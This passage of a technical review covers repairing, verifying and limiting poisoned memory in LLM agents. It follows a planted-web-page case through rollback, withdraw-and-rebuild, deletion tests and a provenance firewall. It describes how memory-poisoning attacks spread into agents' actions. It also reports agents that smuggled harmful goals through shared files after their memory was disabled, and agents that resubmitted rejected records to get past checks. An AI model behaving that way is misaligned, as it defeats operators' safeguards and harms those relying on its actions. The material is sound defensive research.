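Useful and malicious memories are often hard to separate. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark with 310 poisoning cases, repair removed the malicious memories and kept the harmless ones in only 56.1% of cases where the poisoning had worked. Repair failed more often by losing harmless memories than by leaving malicious ones. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes letting poisoned memories fade instead. Its system, DREAM, uses weak cues to expose them and then has the agent forget them selectively. But a memory that fades gradually can presumably still mislead an agent until it is gone.

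### Restoring a complete earlier state

Rollback is difficult because changing one fact can alter several database entries, such as the new version, the pointer that marks it as active, and the event log. An operator who restores only one of them may leave a mixture of old and new entries. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by saving the complete list of active versions before an update. After a fault, the software restores the entire list without having to identify which entries the fault changed.

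MemTxn was tested on memories built from 58 chat histories and ten LoCoMo conversations, with four kinds of fault injected. In the hardest setting, with 64 active entries and 16 affected ones, it restored the earlier state in all 272 runs. Undoing a single entry failed in all 136 runs where the fault had left an update half finished or made the event log inconsistent with the store.

MemTxn keeps the displaced versions and marks them as rolled back, so a reviewer can still read them. But it relies on an external detector to find the fault, and Cui and colleagues don't claim that it withstands repeated or concurrent faults. It also doesn't track which conclusions depend on which records, so like any rollback it hides sound records along with contaminated ones.

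When two records conflict, MemTxn also shows the model only the newer one. This suits facts that change over time, but it would be risky in a store under attack, because an attacker could hide a correct record by writing a conflicting one later. In one benchmark question, the memory first held that the film director Cédric Klapisch was a citizen of France and later that he was a citizen of Malaysia. MemTxn led the model to answer "Malaysia", and the benchmark counted this as correct because it defines the latest statement as true. Showing only the newer record raised the F1 score on this benchmark by 17 to 24 points over ordinary embedding search in five representative settings.

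### Withdrawing first, then rebuilding

In the methods so far, the timing of the repair has played no role. An agent that retrieves m6 while the software is still rewriting m3 could place another order. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, therefore start by taking every affected record out of service. In the Kestrel case, the repair would go like this:

1. The software follows the links from m1 and hides everything it reaches in the store, which is m1, m3, m5 and m6.
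2. It determines how to rebuild each descendant. It can rerun a computation, have a model write a new summary or procedure, or retrain a fine-tuned model. If too little material remains for any of these, the record stays withdrawn.
3. It selects the records that are worth the cost of rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds them in order, so that each new record can draw on those already rebuilt. The analyst would first write a new m3 from m2 alone, and then reconsider m6 on that basis.
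5. It validates each new record and republishes it only if it passes and all the rebuilt records it needs have passed too. Everything else stays hidden.

How the company treats doubtful records at the start therefore matters less, because m5 disappears only until the analyst writes it again from m4.

Agents can't use the withdrawn records during the repair. If the log lists every record in a long prompt as a parent, a single bad page could temporarily hide most of the store. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, repair without the initial withdrawal took about half as long, but all the affected records remained available to agents until the repair finished. When several repairs overlapped, the process took 1.86 times as long, and none of the withdrawn records became visible early.

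The reliability of a new record then depends on how it is validated. Checking only its format gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%. Checking only its performance on test tasks gave 29.8%, and the full set of checks gave zero. Zhao and colleagues caution that passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a record is correct in every future situation. "Prefer Kestrel" would pass any format check, so the company would also have to test whether the remaining evidence supports it.

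MemTxn applies a simple test of this kind to new facts, accepting a value only if all its words appear in the cited passage in the same order. Cui and colleagues tried this on 60 correct facts and 179 that they had altered by inserting a negation, changing the word order or substituting words from elsewhere. The test made no mistakes, while the best of four alternatives accepted 49 of the altered facts. But it suits facts copied from a source better than conclusions. It would reject "Kestrel is fast", because m2 contains "9 days" but not the word "fast". It would also accept m1, which matches the planted page.

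### Choosing what to rebuild

Rebuilding costs model calls, and some records aren't worth the expense. MemoRepair gives each record i a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the software rebuilds the record and 0 if it doesn't. The software then maximizes

Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever i needs j.

The parameter λ sets how much cost counts against value. The condition prevents the software from selecting a record without its prerequisites and excludes records that can't be rebuilt at all.

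This example has four withdrawn records with made-up values and costs. It uses λ = 0.3, as Zhao and colleagues did in their main tests. A might be a meeting summary that agents seldom read, B a checklist based on A that they use daily, D a long market report, and C a comparison that needs both A and D.

| Record | Value | Cost | Needs | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | nothing | −0.1 |
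| B | 1.0 | 1 | A | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | A and D | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 2 | nothing | −0.5 |

A isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but B can't be rebuilt without it, and together they give −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6. C would add 0.3, but it requires D, which subtracts 0.5. Rebuilding all four therefore gives −0.1 + 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, and rebuilding A, C and D without B gives −0.3. The best choice is to rebuild A and B and leave C and D withdrawn. If λ were below about 0.23, it would be best to rebuild all four, and if λ were above 0.6, it would be best to rebuild none.

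Nobody can list every combination for thousands of records, so MemoRepair turns the problem into a network of pipes. A pipe runs from the start to each record with a positive net value, here B (capacity 0.7) and C (0.3). Each record with a negative net value, here A (0.1) and D (0.5), has a pipe to the end. Pipes of unlimited capacity run from each record to those it depends on. The software looks for the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that, when cut, stops all flow from start to end. This is a standard problem with fast exact solutions. In the example, it cuts the pipe into C and the pipe out of A, for a total of 0.4. A and B are still connected to the start, so MemoRepair rebuilds them. Their combined net value is the sum of the positive net values minus the cut, 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

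In all six of Zhao and colleagues' main comparisons, the exact solution rebuilt more records at lower cost than a simple rule that picks records by their ratio of value to cost. But the method takes each record's value as given, so the company would have to set it, perhaps from how often its agents retrieve the record.

### How much comes back

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on ToolBench, a collection of tasks for agents that use tools, and MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks spread over many sessions. They simulated deletions, in which a source disappears, corrections, in which the operator supplies a replacement, and migrations, in which a tool's interface changes. The table shows the share of descendants that each method rebuilt, out of those that could be rebuilt. The cost is relative to attempting every feasible repair.

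| Benchmark and event | Rebuilt by MemoRepair | Rebuilt when attempting all | Cost of MemoRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, migration | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, migration | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

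The selection rule recovers more than 90% of what was recoverable for 57% to 76% of the cost. But little was recoverable after a deletion. On MemoryArena, 19 out of 20 descendants stayed withdrawn, mostly because rebuilding them would have required the deleted source. Much more could be rebuilt after a correction on both benchmarks. The company therefore has a practical reason to find out from the auditor what really happened, beyond establishing that the page was planted. It could rebuild more if it had a true statement about Kestrel's safety to replace m1.

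Zhao and colleagues also tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, on the same events. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records remained available to agents, which shows how much an ordinary update leaves in place. MemoRepair's figure was 0%, but that result is guaranteed when the graph is complete, because MemoRepair hides everything reachable from the root and the metric counts how many of those same records are still visible. Simply removing all the descendants also scores zero.

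Rebuilding records improved the researchers' task score only slightly more than simply removing them. After deletions on ToolBench, the score was 2.78 points below normal without repair, 1.96 below with everything withdrawn, and 1.60 below with MemoRepair. The researchers computed this score from the number of missing and outdated records that each task used, not from how well agents did the tasks. The formula penalizes a visible false record only one and a half times as much as a missing one, which seems much too lenient for a record that recommends an unsafe supplier.

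Some agents store a skill as a small fine-tuned model, and hiding text records doesn't change the model's weights. In a test with such a model, withdrawing records stopped agents from using outdated ones but suppressed 12.5% of the material the model was supposed to forget, compared with 8.7% without any repair. Retraining the model alone suppressed 85.7%, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information because the old records were visible. Doing both suppressed 86.4% and brought the use of outdated records to zero. Training a new model from scratch on clean material suppressed 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computing as retraining.

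### Why the sources have to survive

The information a memory kept before an attack determines what can be rebuilt afterward. Kwon (2026) shows this with simple sums in *Reclaim Evaluation*. A customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, but someone claims that the pens come to $27, so the model totals the purchase at $55 instead of $46. A later session receives only a short memory of the first one and a correction saying that the figure for the pens is wrong.

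With the most heavily compressed memories, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 found the right total in 99% to 100% of cases if the memory contained the quantities and prices, but never if it contained only the wrong total. Adding filler text to the memories with only the wrong total didn't help, which rules out length as the explanation. With milder compression, both kinds of memory still included the prices, and the difference mostly disappeared.

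Keeping the wrong total was also worse than having an empty memory. Both models always declined to answer when memory was empty, but with the wrong total in memory, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Four of the eight models Kwon tested, all four from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined in both situations when they could answer freely. When the answer format required a number, they repeated the old wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases. A purchasing agent faces much the same situation when an order form requires it to name a supplier.

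These results support keeping a conclusion hidden if the company can't rebuild it, because an agent that lacks the sources can't correct it and may well repeat it. They also support keeping the old conclusion out of the prompt while a model writes the new one. When Kwon's memory contained both the prices and the wrong total, Llama's success rate fell from 100% to 95%, although Claude Sonnet and Opus still always found the right answer.

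Keeping sources takes some planning. Kwon's best memories came from a template built around the figures that mattered. When a weak model wrote the memory with a one-line instruction to keep the sources, later corrections succeeded in 49% to 88% of cases, compared with 100% when a leading model wrote it. Sums are also an easy case, because a few numbers determine the answer. For m3, the analyst would need the delivery time in m2 and perhaps those of other suppliers, since "fast" is a comparison.

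### A few missing links

MemoRepair can only hide what the derivation graph connects to the root. Zhao and colleagues removed a small random share of the links and measured how many affected records then stayed visible. The results follow a simple formula quite closely. If a record hangs on a chain of n links, and each link is missing with probability p, the withdrawal fails to reach it with probability

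1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Zhao and colleagues don't use this formula. The last column is a separate calculation with n = 19, which fits their figures well.

| Links missing | Affected records still visible | 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The average record in these tests behaves as if the withdrawal had to pass through 19 consecutive links to reach it. The actual chains may be longer or shorter, because a record can have several parents and the software finds it if any path to it is intact. If the pattern also holds for smaller losses, more than 1% of the affected records would stay visible once the log missed more than about one link in 1,900.

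By this standard, asking a model to record dependencies isn't good enough, given how many links it missed in some of the Tether tests. The Kestrel records can tolerate more missing links because only three links separate m1 from the order. With 5% of links missing, the withdrawal would fail to reach the order 14% of the time. The longer agents build on each other's conclusions, the more complete the log has to be.

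### Different treatment for different records

MemoRepair sorts records by how the software can rebuild them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, sort them by what they are, and include actions. (Despite the similar name, MemTX has no connection with MemTxn.) When someone retracts a record, the software visits all its descendants and treats each according to its type:

| Type of descendant | Treatment |
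|---|---|
| Belief | revoked for good |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | quarantined until someone rebuilds it from the remaining sources |
| Reversible action | compensated |
| Irreversible action | logged as a leaked effect |

In the Kestrel case, MemTX would revoke m1, m3, m5 and m6, assuming the company stores all four as beliefs. The software would have to create m5 as a new record with m4 as its only parent.

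Li and colleagues checked by machine that their software maintains two invariants, which are rules that must hold in every state, and a corollary. The first invariant governs irreversible tool calls, which MemTX blocks while certain draft records are still waiting for approval. The second requires that after a retraction, no descendant remains in use and every action among the descendants has an entry as compensated or leaked. The corollary is:

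if r is committed, no record in Anc(r) is revoked,

where a committed record is one that has passed the checks for general use, and Anc(r) is the set of its ancestors.

The checking program tried 10,000 random sequences of operations. It also went through all 5,530,160 distinct states that a simplified version of the system can reach with up to four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps. It found no violations in the final version. It had earlier found an error in which cancelling a transaction did not trigger the withdrawal of some descendants, and Li and colleagues fixed it. A fault that requires five records could still exist. The check covers only the bookkeeping, so it does not protect against links that an agent never declared.

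Li and colleagues then built 90 test cases with language models, 60 of them traps such as a polluted tool result or an outdated record. Another 56 cases combine several problems. They compared MemTX with eight alternatives, including three published systems to which they had added one MemTX feature. The table shows the share of cases that each handled correctly.

| Model | MemTX, 90 cases | Best alternative, 90 cases | MemTX, 56 harder cases | Best alternative, 56 harder cases |
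|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

In a further test with 24 refund cases, MemTX never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value. The alternatives did so in 12.5% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the model. The researchers designed the cases around the failures MemTX is meant to prevent, so its good result is expected. However, the harmless control cases show that it didn't succeed by blocking everything.

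The success rate fell by about 11 points when MemTX did not withdraw descendants. When Li and colleagues revoked every descendant instead of treating each type differently, no score changed, but the software lost its record of which actions someone still had to compensate for. MemTX also does not rebuild the quarantined summaries by itself. In two of the longest chains, it withdrew everything correctly, but the agent never wrote the new conclusion.

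Every method failed on one type of case with every model. An agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source, and then acted on it. MemTX checks the parents that an agent declares, so it had nothing to check. A log of everything in the prompt, as in LinEra, would have recorded the link even without a declaration.

Some agents also got around MemTX by resubmitting, in a new transaction, an outdated record it had rejected for arriving after a newer one. The new transaction started from a state that already included the newer record, so the old one no longer counted as late. A retracted claim could return in a similar way, since a fresh copy of m1 would have no revoked parent. This is another reason to block the planted page itself.

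### Orders that have already gone out

Changing the company's memory will not recall order a1. Uyar leaves such effects out of scope, and Zhao and colleagues repair only what is in the store. In MemTX, "compensated" means that the log contains an obligation to undo the action, not that anyone has done so. A fixed list of tools determines whether an action counts as reversible. Li and colleagues point out that a refund may be reversible until it settles, but their software can't represent that change. Similarly, Kestrel might accept a cancellation of the order on the first day but not once it has shipped the valves.

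Rollback and replay can make matters worse. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent that restarts from an earlier state may resend a request in slightly different words. An outside system treats it as new, so the agent can make the same payment twice. The agent can also reuse a permission it had already used up. Suppose the company restores its memory to a point before a1 and reruns the purchasing agent. The agent finds no record of an order and still needs valves, so it orders them again, perhaps 48 instead of 50. The supplier's system might have recognized an exact duplicate, but it would not recognize the changed order as one.

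*Always-On Agents* proposes recording irreversible effects and returning the recorded result during a replay instead of sending the request again. In the Kestrel case, the purchasing agent would receive the original order confirmation, and the supplier would not receive a second order. This is safe, but letting the agent continue as if the order were fine would be misleading. The replay should stop at a1 and hand the order to a person or a separate cancellation step.

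Tool calls that only read information are less dangerous to repeat, but they may return a different result. If Kestrel's delivery time has risen from 9 days to 12 since the analyst wrote m3, a rerun that queries the supplier again will base its conclusion on 12 days. The newer figure is better for the company's future decisions, but an investigator who wants to know what the analyst would have written without m1 needs the recorded figure of 9 days.

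The record of a1 must survive the repair. If it is in the part of the store that a rollback restores, the rollback deletes the only sign that there is an order to cancel. The company should therefore log actions separately, with the order number, the time and the records the decision was based on. It can then cancel the order while Kestrel still accepts cancellations. If the valves have already arrived, the warehouse can use the order number to identify which ones to inspect before anyone installs them.

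## Checking whether the false claim is really gone

The company has now hidden m1, m3 and m6, kept m5, and had the analyst write a new conclusion from the delivery time alone. The repair software reports that every step succeeded, but the purchasing agent may still choose Kestrel for the old reason. After dependency-guided repair, for example, 26.6% of the corrected answers became wrong again when a fresh agent used the repaired memory.

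"The claim is gone" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim of success | Test | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The root is removed | Look up m1 by its identifier and search the store's files for its text | m3 and m6 have their own text |
| The known descendants are inactive | Follow the graph from m1, check the status of every record it reaches, and run searches from each agent's account | The graph may lack some descendants |
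| The failure doesn't return | Give a fresh agent the repaired store, ask it questions and repeat the task that went wrong | The questions may miss a case |

The searches have to be run from each agent's account because access rules can differ. A search that returns nothing to the analyst might still return m6 to the purchasing agent. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory shared by several parties, tests whether an agent provides, withholds or deletes information according to who is asking.

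Checking the known descendants relies on the same graph as the repair, so it can't find descendants missing from that graph. If the log lacks the link from m1 to a weekly supplier report, both the repair and the check miss the report. A test of behaviour doesn't depend on the graph, so it can reveal the gap.

Such tests are still uncommon. Lin and colleagues name post-deletion verification as one of the field's key gaps. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, found less evidence on repairing descendants than on how contaminated material becomes active. Some of the studies it selected removed or repaired a source without proving that its descendants were gone.

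### Where a claim can survive

An untracked summary is the most obvious place for the false claim to remain. The weekly supplier report would be an untracked summary if the logistics agent had heard about the audit in an unlogged direct message.

The claim may also be in an agent's private notes or an ordinary file. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and then disabled their memory interface. Some agents passed the goals on to later agents through shared files.

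If the purchasing agent began its session before the repair, m6 may still be in its prompt, which is easy to forget. Hermes, an agent framework, copies its memory into the prompt when a session starts, so later corrections change the store at once but reach the prompt only in the next session. The company therefore has to end open sessions and should also check unfinished plans and working summaries.

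Caches and indexes can also hold copies of the false claim. OpenClaw, another framework, keeps its memory in text files and searches an index built from them. If someone corrected a file without updating the index, a search could return the old text. History tables like Mem0's also keep deleted text, though it does no harm until software reads or restores it. A model that the company fine-tuned on the contaminated records needs a separate test with its memory switched off.

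A record can also survive in the store without turning up in searches. According to Lin and colleagues, the MemCut benchmark therefore tests recovery in two ways, once through ordinary retrieval and once by giving a model the surviving records directly. The second test is stricter, and it matters because a new embedding model or a differently worded query could retrieve a record that earlier searches missed.

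### Deleting the source compared with deleting its descendants

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent can still reveal after a deletion. The agent received a message containing an invented secret, such as a private code. The software stored the message and built a summary by joining all stored messages. It then deleted the original message but left the summary in place.

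For each secret, the researchers also prepared a control agent that had the same background information but never received the secret. They asked both agents one direct question and compared how often each gave the exact answer:

ΔRec = P(recovered | exposed, then deleted) − P(recovered | never exposed).

The control rules out lucky guesses and background knowledge. With Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 68.0 percentage points on 200 profiles and 64.0 points on another 200 with unfamiliar names and wording. The control agents never produced a secret. Deleting the source was enough when the memory contained individual messages but no summary.

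A secret predictably survives in a word-for-word copy. A second experiment is closer to the Kestrel case, because the complete secret no longer appeared anywhere in memory. Each secret consisted of a region, a word and a number, and the memory contained the rule for combining them. The table shows the range of ΔRec across three models and two sets of 104 profiles.

| What remained in memory | ΔRec |
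|---|---|
| The complete secret | 54–100 points |
| All three parts, in separate records | 62–99 points |
| Nothing, after deletion along the recorded lineage | 0 |
| Two of the three parts | 0 |

A search for the text of the secret would have found nothing in the second row, yet the models usually reconstructed the secret. In the last row, no model recovered the whole secret, but the region still appeared in the replies for 69 to 104 of the 104 profiles. A test that looks only for the complete claim would miss these partial leaks. Similarly, an agent might no longer say that Kestrel passed its audit but still mention the date of the certificate.

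Deletion along the recorded lineage removes every summary built from the deleted message and rebuilds it from the remaining messages. This brought recovery to zero wherever Saleh and colleagues tried it, but they had recorded every link, so the result confirms only that the method works when the graph is complete. They call it an idealized upper bound and leave incomplete records and model-written summaries for later work.

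Their experiments also show two ways a test can mislead. The first is that an agent that reveals a secret during a test may store its own answer, which creates a new copy. When the researchers allowed this with Qwen, the number of profiles whose secret was produced in a fresh session rose from 64 of 76 to all 76. The effect was weaker or absent with the other two models. A filter that blocked the exact secret prevented the new copy but left the existing summary in place.

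Scoring can also hide a failure. The scoring program checked one field of the reply for the answer, but the original prompt specified a different field. Two models therefore scored zero, although the secret appeared in 77 of one model's 104 replies and 78 of the other's. The company should examine the full replies rather than rely on a single extracted field.

In this benchmark, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came with the first question, so further questions added almost nothing. That probably won't hold for a false claim that affects decisions. An agent can recite a code when asked for it, but "prefer Kestrel" may surface only when someone needs valves.

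### What happens when agents clean up their own memory

*MemSecBench* follows each malicious claim through three stages. In the write stage, an agent encounters the claim during an ordinary task, for example in a file or on a web page. In the execute stage, the agent starts a new session with a task in which the stored claim could do harm. In the forget stage, the agent compares its memory with the authoritative files in its workspace and deletes or corrects whatever is unsafe. Nobody tells the agent which record is malicious, so it has to find the record itself.

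The benchmark combines two agent frameworks, four memory systems and three models, which gives 24 configurations. The table shows the averages.

| Result | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The store keeps the malicious claim | 84.2% | all cases |
| A later task retrieves it | 76.1% | all cases |
| The agent follows it | 53.7% | all cases |
| The intended harm occurs | 50.3% | all cases |
| The claim is gone after the repair | 86.3% | cases with the claim in memory |
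| All required harmless memories remain | 62.5% | cases with the claim in memory |
| Both | 56.1% | cases with the claim in memory |

How well the repair works depends on the agent framework as well as the memory system. With A-MEM, agents in the OpenClaw framework succeeded in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, while agents in Hermes succeeded in 21% to 49%. A company therefore can't assume that a result from another installation will hold for its own, even if both use the same memory software.

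The benchmark evaluates a repair by comparing the store before and after. It doesn't use the agent's own report of what it deleted, and a lower search ranking doesn't count as a repair if the claim is still in the store. A language model makes the comparison. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 judgments from the benchmark agreed with the model about 91% of the time.

The execute and forget stages start from separate copies of the poisoned store. Nobody repeats the harmful task after the repair, so the 86.3% measures whether the claim is still in the visible store, not whether the failure would return. The comparison also leaves out caches that the software can't inspect.

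### When leftover errors fade and when they take over

If the repair misses one record, later records might outnumber it or repeat its false claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. Their store starts with ten records about an invented company, some of which contain a false figure. At each step, the software picks eight records at random, the agent answers a question from them, and the software adds the answer to the store. It never deletes anything.

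The false figure took over in about 79% of the 220 runs that started with nine false records. It faded in most of the others, and only 3.6% of runs ended between these outcomes. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the false figure took over in all 20 runs.

The first few answers largely determined the result. In two runs with the same model, seven of the eight records retrieved at the first step were false. In one run the model wrote the true figure anyway, and the share of false records eventually fell to 6.9%. In the other it wrote the false figure, and the share rose to 99.4%. In a smaller set of 15 runs, the state of the store at step two predicted the outcome in 12, and the state at step 30 was no better a predictor.

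Chen and colleagues explain the process with a copy function, γ(φ), which is the probability that the agent writes a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved records is false. If f is the false share of a store with n records, the expected change per step is

(γ_eff(f) − f) / n,

where γ_eff(f) is the average of γ over the possible selections of eight records. The false share tends to rise if the agent writes false answers more often than their current share, and to fall otherwise. This describes only the average. For four of the five models the share should have fallen from its starting point, yet 68% to 82% of their runs ended with the false figure in control.

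The company is more likely to have one leftover false record among many correct ones. Suppose the software retrieves k of n records at random, and the agent repeats a lone false record among them with probability g. The next record is false with probability gk/n. The share of false records is 1/n, so it grows on average if g is greater than 1/k, or 12.5% when the software retrieves eight records. Chen and colleagues also give 1/k as the threshold. Retrieving more records per question gives a leftover record more chances to spread, unless the additional correct records make the agent less likely to repeat it.

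A model's own knowledge offers some protection against false records. When every retrieved record was false, models repeated the falsehood in 71% of cases for the facts they knew least about and 41% for those they knew best. Facts about a small valve maker are probably among those that models know least about.

The search method matters even more. With one false record in ten at the start, replacing random selection with an embedding search reduced takeovers by 50 percentage points, so at least half of the runs must have gone wrong under random selection. An embedding search returns the same records for the same question, so a leftover false record may reach the prompt every time or never, depending on its rank. The thresholds above assume random selection and can't be applied directly to an ordinary vector store.

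Correct records help most if they arrive early. Chen and colleagues added 15 true answers over 150 steps, again starting with nine false records. The false figure took over in 20% of runs when the true answers came first, 33% when they were spread out, 40% when they came last, and 47% when there were none. There were only 15 runs of each kind, but the ranking was the same with 220. Early records count for more because the store is still small. One true record reduces the false share by 9% in a store of ten and by 0.6% in a store of 160.

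Checking a store against its own records is unreliable, however. When Chen and colleagues admitted new records only if they agreed with the majority, and the majority was false, the share of false records rose to about 99% with every model. The company should instead compare its records with the register, the supplier and the auditor.

### Correcting a claim instead of removing it

The company could leave m1 in place and add a notice that the claim has been withdrawn. This may be the only option for a store that doesn't allow deletion. The evidence on how well a notice works is mostly indirect. *MemSecBench* counts both deletion and correction as repair, so its results don't separate them.

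Kwon's experiment with sums, described in the previous section, comes closest to a direct comparison. Models could use a correction when the memory still held the prices, even with the wrong total next to them, but some repeated the wrong total when nothing else was left. A notice apparently works fairly well if the model has something to replace the withdrawn claim with, and poorly otherwise.

Two studies that Lin and colleagues cite fit this cautious view. In one, when notes overstated a user's claim, editing them made agents rely on the claim less. In the other, agents could still act on a policy after it had been replaced. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues added true records without removing any false ones. This helped, but even with the best schedule, the false figure prevailed in a fifth of the runs.

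A notice in a separate record also fails if the search returns the claim without it. "The report of Kestrel's safety audit is withdrawn" resembles m1 but not m6, so the purchasing agent could read "prefer Kestrel" and never see the notice. Consolidation is another risk, because a model that drops "according to its website" might also drop "is withdrawn" from the notice.

Unlike removal, a notice could stop the research agent from storing the claim again after another visit to the planted page, provided the software checks notices before each write. It makes sense to use both, hiding m1 and its unsupported descendants from retrieval and keeping the notice where the software will check it.

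### Testing the Kestrel repair

Lin and colleagues define successful forgetting as a limit on how often a claim reappears:

Pr[Expose(q, F(M)) = 1] ≤ ε.

Here M is the memory, F(M) is the memory after the deletion, and q is a question drawn from a stated mix. Expose equals 1 if the answer reveals the claim, and ε is the highest rate the company will accept, which it has to set before testing. They recommend direct, paraphrased and associative questions as well as conversations over several turns. For Kestrel, the company could proceed as follows:

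1. **Prepare three copies of the store.** One is the contaminated store from before the repair, and one is the repaired store. The third is a clean control, made from a snapshot that predates m1 with m2 and m4 added again from their sources. If the company built the control by removing m1's known descendants, it would contain any descendant that the repair had missed. All tests run on fresh copies with a simulated ordering system, so that no answer enters the live memory and no order reaches Kestrel.
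2. **Ask directly.** "Did Kestrel Valves pass its safety audit?" If the company knows only that someone planted the page, the agent should answer that it has no reliable evidence. "No, it failed" would be another unsupported claim.
3. **Paraphrase.** "Has anyone independently cleared Kestrel's valves for use?" Different wording matters because an embedding search may return different records.
4. **Ask about consequences.** "Which supplier do we prefer, and why?" and "Do Kestrel's valves need an inspection on delivery?" An agent that skips the inspection is still relying on the audit, even if it never mentions it.
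5. **Ask about what should remain.** The agent should still know that Kestrel delivers in 9 days, is on the national register and may bid.
6. **Rerun the original task.** The purchasing agent receives the request that led to a1. The company runs this first without web access, to test the memory alone, and then with access, to find out whether the research agent picks up the planted page again.

Asking the questions of the contaminated copy tests whether they can detect the audit claim. If the claim doesn't appear in those answers, its absence from the repaired store's answers isn't evidence that it is gone.

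One clean answer to each question isn't enough. If n independent questions produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below ε when (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That takes 59 questions for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. Repeating one wording 59 times doesn't count as 59 independent questions, because the search may return the same records each time. The result applies only to questions like those in the test.

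Kestrel's fast delivery may be a good reason to choose it, so the test should check whether the agent picks Kestrel more often with the repaired store than with the clean control. If it does so in about 40% of runs with either store, 100 runs of each kind give a margin of error of about 14 points for the difference. This comparison could miss a small remaining influence, so someone should also read the agent's stated reasons for each choice and look up which records it retrieved.

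If a test fails, those retrieved records are where to look for what the repair missed. The company can trace them back as it did the original order, repair the store again and repeat all the tests. It should also repeat the tests after the first few days of normal use, when a leftover record that agents have begun to copy is easier to find and there are still few copies to remove.

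## Limiting what a claim of doubtful origin can cause

Repair and testing start only when somebody suspects a claim. By then the purchasing agent had already placed order a1, and the company could at best cancel it. A complementary mechanism uses a record's origin to limit which actions the record may justify. It applies as soon as the store accepts the record and doesn't require anyone to know that the claim is false. The research agent could still store m1 and the analyst could still read it, but m1 alone could not lead to a payment.

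### No more authority than the source had

The limit is useless if a summary can remove it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues, whose work on laundered memories appeared in an earlier section, therefore propose a non-amplification rule. When a model consolidates observations into a memory, no claim in that memory may have more authority than the least trusted source behind it. For a claim q in a memory m,

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) },

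where supp(q) is the set of observations that support q. The only exception is an event that the platform itself records, such as a user's click on a confirmation button. It counts only for the same user, target, kind of action and scope.

The limit is calculated in much the same way as in the label-join rule, but it stays with the record and applies to actions in later sessions. FIDES, according to Ouyang and Hou, discards its labels at the end of a run.

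In the Kestrel case, the word "safe" in m3 has the authority of a web page, and so does m6, however often the agents rewrite them. The word "fast" could keep the higher authority of the supplier's interface. Like the label-join rule, this rule is too strict with m5, but that does less harm here than in a retraction because m5 stays in the store and agents can still read it.

*ClawMMU* (2026), a memory manager for agents, applies the same rule and connects it with retraction. Each record stores a version number for every source behind it. When the owner revokes a source, the software raises that source's number, which invalidates every record that has the old one.

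### How the firewall decides

Xu, Xiao and colleagues enforce their rule with the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, software that sits between an agent, its memory and its tools. It stores each memory as

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e),

where c is the text, s the source, τ the trust level, h the history of transformations and r the risk labels, and e marks material from outside. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The model writes only the text. The platform fills in the other fields from its own event log, so a web page gains nothing by stating that the user has confirmed its contents.

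When the agent proposes a tool call, the firewall takes three steps:

1. It looks up the risk class of the call, which designers have fixed in advance from the tool's description.
2. It finds the memories behind the call. If the agent cites them by identifier, it uses those. Otherwise it matches the call's arguments, such as an account or a file, with the stored metadata. It keeps all the matches if there are several, and all the retrieved memories if the match is unclear.
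3. It takes the lowest trust level among these memories and compares it with the level that the risk class requires. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user to confirm.

| Risk class | Examples | Lowest trust level that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Read | search, look at a page | external |
| Navigate | open a saved workflow or an account | user history |
| Effect | send an email, delete a file | user-confirmed |
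| Purchase | pay, book | user-confirmed |
| Credential | change a password | user-confirmed |

No language model takes part in this decision. A trusted tool doesn't raise the level of what it reads, so a web page it reads is still external.

Under this policy, an agent may use m1 to compile a shortlist of suppliers, since that only involves reading. Order a1 is a purchase, and its argument "Kestrel" matches m1, m3 and m6. All three are external, so the firewall blocks the order until a buyer confirms it.

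It would also refuse if the order were based only on the register entry m4, because a trusted tool ranks below a user's confirmation. For purchases, the policy therefore amounts to asking a person unless the store contains proof that the person has already agreed, and provenance makes that proof hard to fake.

### Effect on attacks and on legitimate actions

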